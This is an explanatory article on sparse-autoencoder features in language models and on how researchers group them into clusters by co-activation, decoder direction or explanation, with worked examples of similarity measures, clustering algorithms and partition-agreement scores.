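# Clusters of learned features in neural networks, and whether they reflect the model's own organisation

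## Learned features and what a family of them could be

A neural network such as a language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, layer after layer, before it produces an output. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers stand for. One of their main tools, the sparse autoencoder, breaks the numbers into thousands or millions of simpler components called features. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script, the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in computer code. Nobody can read millions of features one at a time, so researchers sort them into groups, and the groups often look meaningful. It is an open question whether such a group reflects the network's own organisation, because the autoencoder, the text and the labels can each produce groups as well.

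### From activations to features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds one vector per token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called the token's activation. Neurons are the most obvious units to study. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron as one of the intermediate dimensions of the feed-forward block, the part of a layer that transforms each token's vector separately. If every neuron stood for one thing, a person could read an activation number by number.

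Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation for such "polysemantic" neurons is superposition. A network has more things to represent than it has neurons, but only a few of those things occur in any one passage. It can therefore give each thing its own direction in activation space, that is, its own weighted combination of neurons, with a little interference between directions.

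Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with a small calculation. Suppose a single on-off neuron helps to predict the next token in four equally common situations, A to D, each with a different correct token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model predicts A's token correctly and splits its probability evenly among three tokens in the other situations, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the neuron that fires in both.

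A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions instead of neurons. It is a small separate network, and researchers train it on the activations of a finished model to rebuild each activation x as a sum of a few parts:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

Each dᵢ is a vector of length one in the same space as x. The number fᵢ(x) measures how strongly feature i is present, and b is a constant offset. The SAE's encoder computes these strengths, typically as fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ·x + cᵢ) with learned weights wᵢ and a learned constant cᵢ. The decoder adds up the vectors fᵢ(x)dᵢ and the offset b, so dᵢ is called a "decoder direction". The m features form the dictionary, and m is its width.

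Because m is usually much larger than the number of coordinates in x, an activation has endless possible breakdowns. Training settles on one by minimising

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₘ(x))

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The first term punishes a poor copy. The second is the sparsity penalty: every active feature adds to the cost, so for any given token most strengths end up at zero. As Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, a large λ makes the breakdown sparser but loses information, while a small λ gives a better copy and features that are harder to interpret. Neither term depends on what the model's later layers do with the activation. An SAE can thus find directions that rebuild activations cheaply without any guarantee that the model uses them.

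Dictionaries have grown quickly. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on a one-layer model of 512 neurons, concentrating on an SAE with 4,096 features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the real ones, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the widest dictionary, roughly 65% of the features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

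### How a feature gets its explanation

A trained SAE supplies numbered features without names. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL, and other groups soon applied the method to SAE features. A language model receives passages on which a neuron or feature fires and writes a short description of what they have in common. A model then receives only the description and predicts where the same neuron or feature will fire on other text. The score measures how closely the prediction matches the actual activations, with 1 being a perfect match. Most of the early results were poor. Feldhus and Kopf point out that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or more.

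Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a cheaper version for SAEs. They ran models over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they gave the explainer, the language model Llama 3.1 70B, 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the tokens where the feature fired highlighted and the activation strengths listed. A million explanations made this way cost about $200. Because the passages are short, a feature that tracks something across several paragraphs will probably get a bad description.

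Researchers score the descriptions in several ways. In simulation, a scoring model predicts the feature's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. In detection, the model predicts whether a passage makes the feature fire. In fuzzing, it is given a passage with certain tokens marked and predicts whether the feature fires on those tokens. A description that names the right token but ignores the context can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection.

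The choice of passages also affects the explainer's description. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the strongest examples tends to give a concise description that misses much of the feature's range, while using examples from every level of strength can give one too broad to mean much. EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad because it includes many uses where the feature doesn't fire, while "stop after don't" is accurate but too narrow because it leaves out "stop" after "won't".

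Some features are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that made the model produce words related to reputation, although the texts that activated it had no simple description. An explanation based only on input text can miss such effects, and two features with similar explanations may have quite different effects.

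Scores give limited protection against bad explanations because they depend heavily on how the explanations are produced and tested. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the text corpus, the random draw of passages, the explainer and the phrasing of the explanation, and compared the resulting variation in scores with the variation between three SAE designs. Together, the pipeline choices accounted for more of the variation than the SAE design did, on all four scores tested and in both models. For simulation scores on the small model Pythia-160M, the draw of passages alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the SAE design for less than 7%. The explanations stayed similar in wording even where the scores changed a lot, so stable wording is weak evidence that an explanation fits its feature.

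### Why researchers group features

The simplest reason to group features is that a list of 34 million would be too long for anyone to use, even with a perfect explanation for each. Bills and colleagues had the same problem with neurons. In a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2023), they describe turning each explanation into a numerical vector, clustering the vectors and asking GPT-4 to label each cluster.

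The other reason came from dictionaries of learned features, where Bricken and colleagues noticed that features "appear in clusters". They projected the decoder directions of dictionaries with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features onto a plane using UMAP, which is designed to keep near neighbours close together. Features for Arabic script clustered together, as did features for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. The narrowest dictionary had one base64 feature, the middle one had three and the widest had many more, an effect known as feature splitting.

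Those three base64 features show that members of a family can share a meaning and still make different predictions. One fires mainly on letters, one on digits, and one on strings that encode readable text. The letter and digit features predict largely the same next tokens, except that the digit feature gives much lower weight to another digit. Bricken and colleagues attribute this difference to the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If a second digit had followed the first, the tokenizer would have joined the two into one token.

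Templeton and colleagues drew similar maps for Claude 3 Sonnet, using the angle between decoder directions as the distance. They found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, also in San Francisco, near the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further out, and those for tourist attractions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still. The neighbours of an immunology feature formed several distinct clusters, including one for specific diseases, one for vaccines and other techniques, and one for legal immunity, which lay well apart from the rest. The neighbours of an inner conflict feature had recognisable themes, but no clear borders separated them. Templeton and colleagues chose these neighbourhoods because they found them interesting, so the maps show that related features can lie close together, but not how often they do.

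Here, a *cluster* is any set of features that a grouping procedure puts together. Calling it a *feature family* adds the claim that its members share a meaning or a role. Features that are close together on the maps can look like a family, but the maps don't show why they are close.

### Four sources of one cluster

The days of the week are a convenient test case. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped the decoder directions of dictionaries for GPT-2, a small language model, and found a cluster that responded to these days. When they rebuilt activations from that cluster alone, the days lay in calendar order around a circle. A cluster like this could have any of four sources, and each leads to different predictions.

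If the model computes with the weekday features as a unit, later layers should use them together. Moving an activation from Monday's position to Tuesday's should then shift the model's answer to "two days after Monday" by one day, and an equally large push in an unrelated direction should not. Engels and colleagues conclude from intervention experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in such tasks. The same cluster of features is still compatible with a unit that has seven separate states or one that varies continuously. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activations of Llama-3.1-8B around the weekday circle at an early layer. The model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly in between, which fits seven separate states better than continuous variation.

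The dictionary could also have split one representation into several features, and Engels and colleagues explain how. Suppose the model represents the weekday as a position in a plane. Two decoder directions would be enough to reconstruct every position, but both would often have to be active at once, which increases the sparsity penalty. The penalty is lower if the dictionary learns many directions spread around the plane, so that usually only one has to be active. Each direction is similar to its neighbours, so a grouping procedure will put them together. On this account, the plane is part of the model's own organisation, but the dictionary determines how many weekday features there are and where the borders between them fall. A dictionary with a different width or random starting point should then divide the same plane differently.

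A third candidate explanation is the text the model learns from. Weekday names occur near one another and in the same kinds of sentence, so any system that learns word statistics will tend to place them together. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) reports that how often two month names occur together depends mainly on how far apart the months are in the calendar. Simple word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word and learn only from such co-occurrences, arrange the months in a circle. If text is enough to explain the weekday cluster, a similar cluster should appear in a model this simple, even though it has no later layers that could use the cluster.

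The explainer cannot have produced the cluster in GPT-2, because Engels and colleagues grouped directions, not descriptions. But it could easily produce a similar one. For example, one feature might fire on "Monday" in bus timetables and another on the opening hours of shops. An explainer might describe both as "references to days and schedules", and a procedure that compares descriptions would then group them, even if their directions and effects were very different. Changing the explainer, its prompt or its sample of passages should change which features belong to such a cluster, even though the model and the dictionary stay the same.

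### Why the sources are hard to separate

Text is the hardest of the four to isolate because the model learned from text, the SAE learned from activations on text, and the explainer reads samples of it. On the first part of this problem, Bricken and colleagues note that activations reflect both the distribution of the data and what the model does to that distribution, so a dictionary mixes the two.

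A pattern that originates in the text can still have a role in the model. A language model learns to predict text, so if calendar words follow a regular pattern, it may store that pattern and calculate with it. The pattern can also persist without its most obvious cause, which is sentences that mention two months together. When Karkada and colleagues removed every such sentence, the months still formed a circle in embeddings of moderate dimension. Their explanation is that many other words also vary with the season, so the text's statistics still reflect the time of year.

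A circle's shape also does not show how it arose. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), networks that learn modular addition (the arithmetic of clocks and calendars) form circles even when their data contain no correlations. Gupta and colleagues cite evidence that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle yet carry out the calculation without using that circle.

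Whether a concept gets its own feature also depends on both the text and the dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their widest dictionary. Across chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a concept was more likely to have its own feature the more often it appeared in the text, and wider dictionaries included features for rarer concepts. Gaps in a family of borough features would therefore be weak evidence of gaps in the model's knowledge. Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether the frequency threshold depended on the model's training data or the SAE's, because they had trained the SAEs on a mixture of text very similar to Sonnet's training data.

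## How features are grouped by activation, direction and explanation

To group features, researchers usually choose a measure of how similar two features are, compute it for every pair, and divide the resulting matrix or graph into clusters. The measure can be based on when the features fire, their decoder directions or their explanations. Changing the measure or the clustering method can change which features share a cluster, even when the model, the dictionary and the text stay the same.

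Comparing every pair of features becomes impractical in large dictionaries. A dictionary with 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, which an ordinary computer can handle, but the 34-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has nearly 600 trillion. Researchers with large dictionaries have to drop features or keep only the strongest pairs, which also affects the clusters.

### Similarity from joint firing

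To compare features by when they fire, a researcher divides the text into windows, such as single tokens or blocks of 256 tokens, and notes which features fired in each. Features i and j then have four counts: n₁₁ windows where both fired, n₁₀ where only i fired, n₀₁ where only j fired, and n₀₀ where neither did. Let nᵢ and nⱼ be the number of windows in which each fired, and N the total number of windows. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, compared five coefficients that need only these counts:

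- Jaccard = n₁₁ / (n₁₁ + n₁₀ + n₀₁)
- Dice = 2n₁₁ / (nᵢ + nⱼ)
- Overlap = n₁₁ / min(nᵢ, nⱼ)
- Simple matching = (n₁₁ + n₀₀) / N
- Phi = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(nᵢ(N − nᵢ)nⱼ(N − nⱼ))

Jaccard is the number of windows in which both features are active, divided by the number in which at least one is. Dice equals 2J/(1 + J), where J is the Jaccard value, so it ranks pairs in the same order. Overlap is the share of the rarer feature's windows in which the other feature is also active. Simple matching is the share of all windows in which the features are either both active or both inactive. Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two features, with each window marked 1 if the feature is active and 0 if it isn't.

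Two further measures come from information theory. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the number of joint firings with the number expected if the features were independent:

PMI = ln(N·n₁₁ / (nᵢnⱼ))

Mutual information (MI) averages the same kind of logarithm over all four combinations of firing and silence, weighting each by how often it occurs. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then

MI = Σ p(a, b) ln[p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))]

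In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) divide the mutual information between features i and j by √(HᵢHⱼ), where Hᵢ and Hⱼ are the features' entropies, which measure how unpredictable their firing is. The result is a normalised mutual information between 0 and 1.

An invented example shows how much these measures differ. In 10,000 windows, feature A fires in 1,000. Features B and C fire in 100 windows each, always with A and never with each other. For instance, A might respond to any weekday, B only to Monday and C only to Tuesday. For A and B, the four counts are 100 (both fire), 900 (A without B), 0 (B without A) and 9,000 (neither). For B and C, they are 0, 100, 100 and 9,800.

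| Measure | A and B | B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 0.10 | 0 |
| Dice | 0.18 | 0 |
| Overlap | 1.00 | 0 |
| Simple matching | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Phi | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| PMI | 2.30 | −∞ |
| Normalised mutual information | 0.17 | 0.002 |

The two features that never fire together are the more similar pair by simple matching. Their score of 0.98 comes entirely from the 9,800 windows in which neither fires, and it is the lowest score that two features this rare can have. SAE training keeps most features silent most of the time, so nearly all pairs will score close to 1, and the differences between them will mostly reflect how often the features fire.

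Overlap has the opposite weakness. It reaches 1 whenever one feature fires only when the other does, so a feature that fires in every window has an overlap of 1 with every other feature. Phi avoids this because it corrects for how often each feature fires, but its maximum depends on those frequencies. B never fires without A, yet their phi is only 0.30, the highest possible for a pair with these frequencies. A cut-off above 0.30 would therefore miss this pair, even though it is a specific feature nested entirely inside a general one.

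A PMI of 2.30 means that A and B fire together about ten times as often as they would by chance, since e^2.30 is about 10. But PMI is unreliable for rare features. If two features each fired only once in the 10,000 windows, and both in the same window, their PMI would be 9.2, the highest possible value, based on a single coincidence. Researchers who use PMI therefore usually require a minimum count.

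Mutual information doesn't distinguish positive from negative association. Two features that each fire in half the windows and never together have a phi of −1, but their normalised mutual information is 1, the same as for two features that always fire together. The problem is small for sparse features, such as B and C, whose normalised mutual information is only 0.002, because the absence of one rare feature gives little information about whether another fires.

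All these measures are symmetric. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead divides the number of joint firings by one feature's own count, which gives two values per pair. A fires in all of B's windows, so dividing by B's count gives 1. B fires in only a tenth of A's windows, so dividing by A's count gives 0.1. The ratio of the two values always equals the ratio of how often the features fire. Any two features that ever fire together will therefore have unequal values if one is more common, so the difference adds no evidence that A is the more general feature beyond how often each fires.

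### Firing thresholds and text windows

A feature's strength is a continuous number, so researchers have to choose a threshold above which it counts as firing. The simplest rule counts any strength above zero, which Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) used in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* for a model that plans a car's path from camera images. Li and colleagues required a strength above 1 in their dictionary for the language model Gemma-2-2b, which excludes weak firings but also any feature that never gets that strong. To measure how common features are, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) sets one threshold per dictionary at the median of all positive strengths. This excludes about half of all firings, and can entirely exclude a feature that always fires weakly.

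Researchers also filter out features that fire too rarely or too often. Gagvani and colleagues kept only those that fired in 0.5% to 50% of 106,360 driving scenes, which left 258 of 384. Nearly all the excluded features fired too rarely. A lower limit is useful because two unrelated features that each fire in 0.5% of those scenes would fire together in only about three of them, so one or two chance overlaps would change their similarity considerably.

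Features can also be compared by how strongly or how often they fire, not just by whether they fire. Bhalla and colleagues worked with preference data, in which each prompt comes with one chosen and one rejected response. For each feature, they recorded either its highest strength in a prompt or response, or the share of tokens on which it fired. A feature that fires strongly once in a long response has a high maximum but a low share. They also compared features by how their values changed from the rejected response to the chosen one. By that measure, two features can be similar because both tend to have higher values in the responses people chose, even if they seldom fire in the same place.

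The window has an even larger effect than the threshold in some cases. For example, a text of 256,000 tokens might be cut into 1,000 blocks of 256. A Monday feature and a Tuesday feature each fire on 60 tokens, but never on the same token, so their phi across tokens is just below zero. If 20 blocks contain bus timetables that mention each day twice, and each remaining mention is in a separate block, then each feature fires in 40 blocks, 20 of which they share. Across blocks, their Jaccard value is 0.33 and their phi is 0.48.

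Longer windows also capture the surrounding topic. If a third feature fires on bus routes, and only in the 20 timetable blocks, its phi with the Monday feature is 0.70, which is higher than the phi between the Monday and Tuesday features.

Li and colleagues chose blocks of 256 tokens to find features that tend to fire in the same document, even if they respond to different tokens. They took at most four blocks from each of 50,000 documents. On an average token, 41 of the roughly 16,000 features in their dictionary were active, so an average feature was active on about 0.25% of tokens. If those tokens were scattered evenly, the feature would appear in nearly half of all blocks. The actual share is presumably lower, because real firings bunch together in particular documents and the threshold of 1 removes the weakest. Still, a long window can make an ordinary feature look like one that fires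 almost everywhere.

Some dictionaries don't allow a short window for measuring which features fire together. O'Neill and colleagues trained theirs on embeddings of scientific abstracts, in which one vector represents the whole text, so two features "fire together" if both apply anywhere in the same abstract. For the driving model, the natural window is a single camera frame.

### Similarity from directions and explanations

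Comparing decoder directions takes neither a text window nor a firing threshold. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two directions:

cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) = dᵢ·dⱼ / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖dⱼ‖)

When two vectors have length one, their cosine similarity is their dot product, the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Li and colleagues used these dot products directly as a similarity matrix.

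Whether a cosine counts as high depends on the number of dimensions. Activations of Gemma-2-2b have 2,304 coordinates, and random directions in a space of that size have cosines with a standard deviation of about 0.02. The closest of 134 million random pairs would have a cosine of only about 0.12. But Li and colleagues found that a few dimensions account for much more of the variation in real decoder directions than others do, so unrelated features can have higher cosines than this calculation suggests.

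Researchers compare explanations by converting each one to a vector with a text embedding model and taking the cosine between the vectors. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) used vectors with 3,072 coordinates. These coordinates belong to the embedding model and have no connection with the activations of the model under study. Explanations that begin with the same phrase, such as "references to", may also have a fairly high cosine even when their subjects have little in common.

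Researchers can also give a language model a list of explanations and ask it to sort them into groups. The model can ignore stock phrases and follow an instruction such as "separate grammar from subject matter". But this method produces no table of similarities to inspect, and the groups may depend on the wording of the request, the order of the list and how much of it fits into one prompt. If the list is too long, researchers have to split it and then decide which groups from different parts belong together.

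Features can also be compared by the text around the tokens where they activate. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) represents each feature as a graph whose nodes are the tokens most common near strong activations, with links between tokens that occur close together. It treats features with similar graphs as similar. In a proof of concept on GPT-2 Small, the resulting clusters included punctuation-heavy patterns and code-like templates that clustering by decoder cosine similarity did not recover.

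### Why the measures can disagree

The weekday features in the worked example illustrate a general consequence of these definitions. The argument below is based on the formulas, without experimental evidence.

Some features never fire on the same token because each responds to a different word, such as "Monday" or "Tuesday". Token-level co-activation gives every such pair a similarity of zero or slightly less, however closely related their meanings are. They can still end up in one cluster, but only if the dictionary has a general weekday feature that fires with each of them and the cutting method allows indirect links.

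Comparing decoder directions can group the same features, because cosine similarity does not require them to fire together. If the decoder directions for the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle in a plane, neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62, days two steps apart −0.22, and days three steps apart −0.90. If the directions also share a component outside that plane, one that means "weekday" in general, all the cosines rise. When the shared component makes up half of each direction's squared length, they become 0.81, 0.39 and 0.05. Direction similarity therefore groups all seven days most readily when their directions share such a component.

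Grouping by explanation is also likely to join features for different weekdays, because "mentions of Monday" and "mentions of Tuesday" have almost the same wording and meaning. Embeddings of these explanations contain no information about whether the two features ever fire together. Grouping by co-activation in long windows can also join the weekdays, but along with features for timetables, opening hours and anything else that tends to occur in the same documents.

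Features can fire together because they describe different aspects of one token. For the word "Monday" at the start of a sentence, a dictionary might use one feature for the weekday and another for the capital letter. These features would often fire together, but their explanations would have little in common and their directions need not be close.

Low agreement between token-level and directional clusters is therefore not evidence that either set is wrong, because the two measures would disagree about features that are alternatives to each other even in a model with perfectly organised families. For the same reason, a claim that features "cluster together" is hard to assess without knowing the similarity measure and the window of text used.

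### Cutting the similarities into clusters

The simplest way to divide features into clusters is to link every two whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Each connected component, a set of features that can be reached from one another by following links, becomes a cluster. In the worked example, a phi threshold of 0.20 links A to B and A to C, so all three form one cluster even though B and C are never active together. A threshold of 0.35 leaves all three separate.

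Gagvani and colleagues applied this method to the driving model and reported results at several thresholds. At 0.20, 238 of the 258 features formed one component. At 0.35, the main setting, there were four clusters with 64, 36, 34 and 27 features, which left out 97 features. At 0.40, there were six clusters, but two of them had only three features each. The four clusters from 0.35 reappeared at 0.40 with fewer features and still matched the same driving situations. This is reasonable evidence that they don't depend on one choice of threshold, though it gives little information about the range between 0.20 and 0.35, where they presumably separate.

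Chains cause the collapse at low thresholds. With weekday directions spaced evenly around a circle, a cosine threshold of 0.5 links Monday to Tuesday, Tuesday to Wednesday, and so on, until all seven form one component, even though Monday and Thursday point in nearly opposite directions. That grouping is sensible, but in a large dictionary a chain can just as easily run from one topic to another through a few intermediate features. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025), which clustered features by cosine, found that the number of clusters from a graph method varied a lot with the settings. None of the 16 settings it tried gave a partition that met its constraints.

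Spectral clustering avoids thresholds but needs the number of clusters in advance. It puts the similarities into a matrix S and lets D be a diagonal matrix that contains each feature's total similarity to all the others. It then computes

L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2)

where I is the identity matrix. For k clusters, the method takes the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues, which gives every feature k coordinates. Features with strong links get similar coordinates, and an ordinary clustering algorithm such as k-means then divides them into k groups. K-means works by repeatedly assigning each point to the nearest group centre and recomputing the centres. If the graph really consists of k separate pieces, this procedure can recover them exactly. If it doesn't, the procedure still returns k clusters.

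Li, Michaud and colleagues used spectral clustering to divide the Gemma-2-2b dictionary into as few as two or three clusters, which they call "lobes". A division this coarse can separate code from prose. If it didn't place seven weekday features in a cluster of their own, that would be because so few clusters were chosen.

Leiden community detection doesn't need a fixed number. It searches a graph for groups with more internal links than expected, often by maximising a score called modularity:

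Q = Σ [L_c / L − (k_c / 2L)²]

The sum runs over clusters. L is the number of links in the graph, L_c is the number inside cluster c, and k_c is the number of link ends attached to its members. The second term is the share of links expected to fall inside the cluster if links were rearranged at random while every feature kept the same number of them. The algorithm moves features between clusters when this raises the score, then separates poorly connected parts of a cluster. It then treats each cluster as a single node and repeats the process. Many versions have a resolution setting that can be adjusted to produce more, smaller clusters or fewer, larger ones.

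The clusters also depend on which features are linked in the graph being searched. Bhalla and colleagues kept the top 1% of feature pairs by normalised mutual information before running Leiden, then discarded communities with fewer than four features, which left 814 clusters. With roughly 65,000 features, the top 1% amounts to about 21 million links. This cutoff controls the size of the graph, but it keeps the same share of pairs even if the strongest similarities are barely above chance.

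Features can be arranged in a hierarchy using a maximum spanning tree, which connects them with the strongest possible set of links that contains no loops. O'Neill and colleagues removed similarities below 0.1, built such a tree, and pointed each link from the more frequent feature to the less frequent one. If A is linked to B and C and is more frequent than both, it becomes their parent. A family consists of a feature with no incoming link and all the features reached by following the links down from it. To find overlapping and more specific families, the researchers removed the parents and repeated the process, for three rounds in total, and merged near-duplicates.

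A hierarchy found this way needs separate evidence because the procedure would produce one from almost any data. If each pair among three features fires together equally often, the tree still has to drop one of the three links to avoid a loop, so the features look like a chain or a parent with two children. Features also nearly always differ in how often they fire, so the procedure can nearly always put one at the top. A better test is whether the children rarely fire with one another, which the tree doesn't guarantee and O'Neill and colleagues checked separately.

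Ward linkage also builds a hierarchy, but from the bottom up. Every feature starts as its own cluster, and at each step the method merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the total squared distance between features and their cluster centres. For clusters with sizes s and t whose centres are a distance δ apart, the cost of merging is

cost = st / (s + t) × δ²

Ward linkage merges the two clusters whose union least increases the total squared distance between features and their cluster centres. If the centres are δ apart, merging two clusters of 100 features increases this total by 50δ², whereas adding a single feature to a cluster of 100 increases it by about 0.99δ². The method therefore absorbs stray features early and tends to produce clusters of similar size. Li, Wen and colleagues used it on explanations and cut the hierarchy at 10, 30 and 90 clusters. Even with 90 clusters,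 a dictionary of 16,384 features has an average of 182 per cluster, so small families will usually fall within broader clusters. The method also assigns every feature to a cluster, even if its explanation resembles no other.

HDBSCAN is a density-based method that can label features as noise instead of assigning them to a cluster. It finds regions where points lie close together, tracks how these regions split as the required density rises, and keeps the clusters that persist over a wide range of densities. The researcher sets a minimum cluster size instead of a number of clusters. Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space tend to be nearly perpendicular, and therefore about equally far apart, so there may be few dense regions. HDBSCAN can then label most of a dictionary as noise. The clusters it finds may be tighter, but they describe only part of the dictionary.

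Most of these methods return groups even when the data contain none. Neuman, Smiljanić and Rosvall (2025) demonstrated the problem outside interpretability in *Reliable data clustering with Bayesian community detection*, using artificial data with 1,000 variables and known groups. With many groups and few samples, the data were close to pure noise, but hierarchical clustering still found structure. An alternative, the regularised map equation, found none until there were enough samples, and then recovered the groups accurately.

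Neuman and colleagues' method also removes the need to choose a threshold by hand. For each of many thresholds, they calculate how much shorter a description of a random walk along the graph's links becomes when it can refer to clusters, then choose the threshold with the greatest reduction. A graph with too many links has no clear groups, so referring to clusters shortens the description only slightly. A graph with too few links breaks into fragments, and a prior expectation about missing links stops the method from treating those fragments as real clusters. If no partition makes the description shorter, all the variables stay in a single cluster. The driving model's threshold of 0.35 and the post-training study's top 1% have no comparable justification, although real groups should survive moderate changes to either.

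### Comparing two partitions

Checking whether two methods, such as co-activation and direction, give the same clusters requires a score for the agreement between two partitions. Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so counting identical labels works only after the clusters have been matched. Gagvani and colleagues did this when they compared connected components with a method that maximises modularity. After matching each group to the cluster it overlapped most, they found that 94.3% of features had the same label. Both methods started from the same phi values, however, so the agreement supports how the features were divided but not the choice of phi. Unequal cluster sizes can also raise such a score. Putting all 161 clustered features into one group would give 40% agreement, because the largest cluster contains that share of them.

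Adjusted mutual information (AMI) needs no matching and corrects for chance. Let U and V be two partitions of M features. Cluster r of U has a_r members, cluster s of V has b_s members, and the two have n_rs members in common. The mutual information of the partitions is

MI(U, V) = Σ (n_rs / M) ln(M·n_rs / (a_r b_s))

This is high if a feature's cluster in U reveals a lot about its cluster in V. The correction subtracts E, the average value for random partitions with the same cluster sizes:

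AMI = (MI − E) / (½(H(U) + H(V)) − E)

H is the entropy of a partition. For U it is −Σ (a_r / M) ln(a_r / M), and V's is calculated the same way. Identical partitions score 1, and random ones score 0 on average.

Suppose that direction similarity groups four features into {Monday, Tuesday} and {bus, shop}, while co-activation in long windows groups them into {Monday, bus} and {Tuesday, shop}. A feature's cluster in one partition gives no information about its cluster in the other, so MI is 0. Both entropies are ln 2, about 0.69. Four features can be divided into two pairs in three ways. One matches the first partition and has an MI of ln 2 with it, and the other two have an MI of 0, so the average, E, is about 0.23. The AMI is (0 − 0.23) / (0.69 − 0.23), or −0.5, so the partitions agree less than expected by chance.

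The correction matters most when there are many small clusters. If one partition puts every feature in its own cluster, the cluster number identifies the feature, so the uncorrected MI is as high as it can be. But every random rearrangement gives the same value, so the expected value E equals MI and the AMI is 0.

AMI reduces a whole dictionary to one number, so a high score doesn't guarantee that any particular family appears in both partitions, and a few families can match perfectly even when the score is low. If a method leaves some features out, the researcher can exclude them, put them all in one "unassigned" cluster or give each its own, and this choice may change the score. Li, Michaud and colleagues avoided this problem by using spectral clustering, which assigns every feature to a cluster, for both co-activation and direction. Of their five co-activation measures, phi produced the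 clusters that agreed most closely with those formed from directions.

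## Observation: groups of features that fire together

Researchers can group features that fire together without altering the model. They then compare each group with information the clustering didn't use, such as decoder directions or document type, to find out what the group corresponds to. The groups range in size from five features that fire on a single word to half the features in a dictionary.

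### Large groups and types of document

Features that often fire in the same documents might also point in similar directions. Li and colleagues tested this at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. They used the phi coefficient to measure how strongly features co-occurred in 256-token blocks, and divided the dictionary on that basis into two groups, then three. Their text came from The Pile, a public collection that records the source of each document.

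The two groups were roughly equal in size. One was active mainly on code and mathematics, and the other on English prose. Dividing the features into three groups mostly split the prose group, separating chat messages and parliamentary debates from scientific papers. All five measures of co-activation produced the code-and-mathematics group, so it doesn't depend on the choice of phi.

To name the groups, Li and colleagues ran 10,000 documents through the model and noted which group had the largest share of its features firing in each block. They then counted how often each group came first in each type of document. The names therefore describe where the features fire, and a corpus without code could not have produced a code group. Part of the result follows from the text alone, because code and prose use different words. Features for those words will seldom fire in the same block, so a division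 into two groups will tend to follow the sharpest difference in vocabulary in the corpus.

The groups also differed in decoder direction, which was less predictable because phi doesn't use it. Li and colleagues calculated the AMI between the co-activation groups and groups formed from cosine similarity. They also trained a simple classifier on 80% of the features to predict a feature's group from its direction, and tested it on the rest. The AMI was 954 standard deviations above a baseline with shuffled cosine-cluster labels, and the classifier's accuracy was 74 standard deviations above a baseline with random decoder directions.

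Both figures show how unlikely the result would be by chance, but not how closely the groups match. With 16,384 features, even a weak match can be hundreds of standard deviations from zero. For example, if both methods had split the dictionary into two equal halves, the scores for shuffled labels would have a standard deviation of about 0.00006. An AMI 954 standard deviations above zero would then be only about 0.06. With more groups, 954 standard deviations would correspond to a higher score.

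The baselines also can show only that firing and direction are related, not where the relation comes from. Suppose that activations on code differ from those on prose by a roughly constant vector. The SAE has to reconstruct that vector whenever the text is code, and it could do so by adding a little of the vector to the direction of every feature that fires on code. Those features would then point in similar directions even if no later layer treated them as a group. Shuffled labels and random directions remove every source of the relation, including this one, so both tests would still give a large positive result. A stricter baseline would keep the text and the SAE's training but remove what the model had learned, as experiments with randomised models do.

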